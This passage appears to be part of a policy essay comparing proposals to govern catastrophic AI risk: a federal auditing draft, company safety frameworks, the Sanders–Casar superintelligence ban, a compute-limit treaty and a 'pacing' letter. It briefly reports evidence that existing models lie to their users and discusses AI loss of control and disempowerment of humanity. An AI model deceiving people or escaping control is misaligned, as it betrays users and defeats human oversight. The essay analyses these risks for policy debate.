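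The draft would come closer than SB 53 to putting the burden of proof on developers, since a company would have to satisfy an outside auditor. But the developer would choose and presumably pay that auditor, and nobody could sue the auditor for losses from a model it had audited. The main check on a lenient auditor would be the threat of losing its licence. A developer could also publish its risk assessment on the day it released a model, which is too late for anyone who wants evidence before training.

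For three years, the draft would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, probably including much of SB 53. Meanwhile, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Much of the federal draft is unrelated to catastrophe. For example, it would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. This partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues, because a single bill can address the worries that influence voters and also include rules on catastrophic risk.

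The clearest official instruction to stop is in the voluntary 2023 risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes its advice that when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could read this as advice to stop building superintelligence now, but someone who thinks a risk is "present" only when a particular system could cause the catastrophe would read it as advice to carry on. Barrett and colleagues want developers to settle such questions beforehand by setting their own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

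### What companies have promised

SB 53 and the EU code both rely on companies' own frameworks, so their effect depends heavily on what companies put in those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

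Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without defining how to measure them, instead of a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that never states its tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily examine it. They add that an explicit limit would make it obvious when the company relaxed its standards. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

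They also found that companies mostly described research they hoped to do on loss of control rather than safeguards they would have in place. Most avoided committing themselves on major decisions such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could make or veto those decisions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Most of the criteria behind the scores come from the framework of Campos and colleagues, and Campos also worked on the assessment, so a company loses points for departing from one group's idea of good practice. The assessors read documents but did not check what companies actually did. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their best argument that the standard is realistic is that a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, just by copying the best existing practice on each criterion.

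The largest developers rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards once a model reaches a "High" level in areas such as biology or hacking, and stricter ones at a "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's framework has "critical capability levels" that work similarly. Anthropic's policy also has capability thresholds, though the company no longer promises to pause on its own. A test result can therefore trigger a safeguard at any of the three companies, but an employee's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction does not.

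Hubinger's estimate and Anthropic's policy have no formal connection, and a reader of the policy could not work out whether the company would regard 10 percent as too high. This separation is defensible, since a company could hardly run on its employees' hunches.

Several frameworks also compare a company's risk with its competitors'. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could then fall across the industry, for the same reason that every developer can pass a test of marginal risk.

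### A ban that no evidence would lift

Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

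Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Both support the ban, but only Scholz's reason depends on a high estimate of the risk.

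The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Under the first definition, officials would have to decide which tasks to count, because existing models beat nearly everyone at some and fail at others. The second avoids that problem, but testers can't safely let a system try to disempower humanity to find out whether it could.

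An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went further by including systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. A ban in those terms would cover AI about as capable as an ordinary professional, which is far short of what safety advocates usually mean by superintelligence.

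The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter, and would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

Under the bill, demonstrating control would not by itself end either the pause or the ban. The end of the pause depends on whether the department is ready, not on any scientific result, so it could come while nobody knew how to control a more capable system. The department could require a demonstration of control in its rules, but the pause could end without one. The ban would continue unless Congress changed the law, even if researchers found a method of control that satisfied every expert. Unlike the ban, the Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting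 its prohibition.

The department would also enforce a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. These capability thresholds are hard to apply literally. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that existing models already lie to their users, so a ban on any ability to deceive would cover products that millions of people use. To avoid that, someone would have to define how much ability to deceive is too much, and companies already have this difficulty with their own thresholds.

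The penalties are clearer. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two call the "corporate death penalty".

### A treaty argued from 10 percent

Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and that accepting it would be inconsistent with how people manage other risks. They point out that people in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

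Scher and colleagues argue from a risk of 10 percent, although the research leaders of their own institute put it above 90 percent. The lower figure lets them address readers who find the higher one absurd. They attribute the 10 percent estimate to "many" experts, citing, among other evidence, the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that survey, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most respondents gave less than 10 percent. The argument also holds at a lower number. The survey's median of 5 percent, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.05 percent a year. That is five times Britain's upper limit on the yearly risk of one person near a nuclear plant being killed, and 50 times its limit for an accident that kills 100.

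The comparison supports only the claim that the risk is too high. To argue that a treaty is the right way to reduce it, Scher and colleagues rely on the further claim that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If that is true, licensing would not help, because a regulator would not know what to require. This is their main disagreement with Sanders and Casar, whose proposed department would write rules and issue charters for advanced AI short of superintelligence.

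The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start at a threshold ten times higher than the treaty's ban. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so a developer could still train its equivalent under the bill but not under the treaty. Both would let people keep using existing models.

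Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. That choice is a judgement about harms and probabilities, even though the limit itself contains no probability.

The halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Evidence of safety could end it, unlike the permanent ban in the American bill. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and those two governments would have a large say in what evidence was good enough. Either might be tempted to accept weak evidence if it expected to benefit most from resuming development.

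### A request for brakes

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that the world would have the option "to buy time". They gave no probability and did not say what capability should trigger a slowdown or what evidence should end one.

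This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures from people who disagree about the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic both signed it. Kaplan had objected to unilateral commitments, but that objection would not apply to a tool that slowed every company at once. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before government gets involved.

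But somebody must still decide when to use the brake, and two signatories who put the risk at 1 and 50 percent can agree to build one yet disagree completely about whether to use it. Amodei's condition for stopping Anthropic is a belief that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the burden of proof with those who want to stop. Nobody can yet show either that control is possible or that it is impossible, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose the argument.

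### Objections to a ban

On the day Sanders announced his bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, called a ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative (ITIF, 2026). He wanted safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable systems.

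As Castro says, the case for a ban depends on predictions, but so does much of the case against it. The benefits people can already see come from existing systems, and Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. A ban would give up medical and economic gains from systems that nobody has built, and those gains are as speculative as the dangers. The fairest comparison is between future benefits and future risks, and the economists' models of it produce very different results depending on the assumed gains in length and quality of life.

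Castro also objects that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give China the lead without removing the danger. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Sanders responded to worries about China by pointing to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports seeking an agreement with a rival, but it does little to support pausing before reaching one, because Reagan kept building weapons while he negotiated.

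Some people who share Sanders's worries still had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the two lawmakers deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Presidents Trump and Xi. But Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass with Republicans in control of Congress.

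Casar made his best point about who sets the limit when he said that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The rules for aircraft and nuclear plants support this point, and Castro's statement did not address it. Someone could accept it and still reject a ban, preferring, for instance, the federal draft, under which outside auditors would judge what is acceptable.

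### Has a government blocked a release yet?

In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance of this by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was also 50 percent.

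On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute did not count this as blocking a release, because both models were already out. It said it would keep watching, in particular for government action on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The exclusion is correct under the question's wording, but the directive still matters for policy because it shows that an American administration hostile to AI regulation could quickly cut off access to a model, using a power that requires neither an estimate of catastrophe nor a safety case from the developer.

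Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU, whose powers under Article 93 of the AI Act were due to take effect in August 2026. They also thought Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model showed that AI had reached a dangerous level of ability. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold models back themselves. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November fits this second view, and it would not count towards the forecast because the company made the decision itself.

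Expectations about regulation also affect the catastrophe estimates. Some of the same forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protective rules first.
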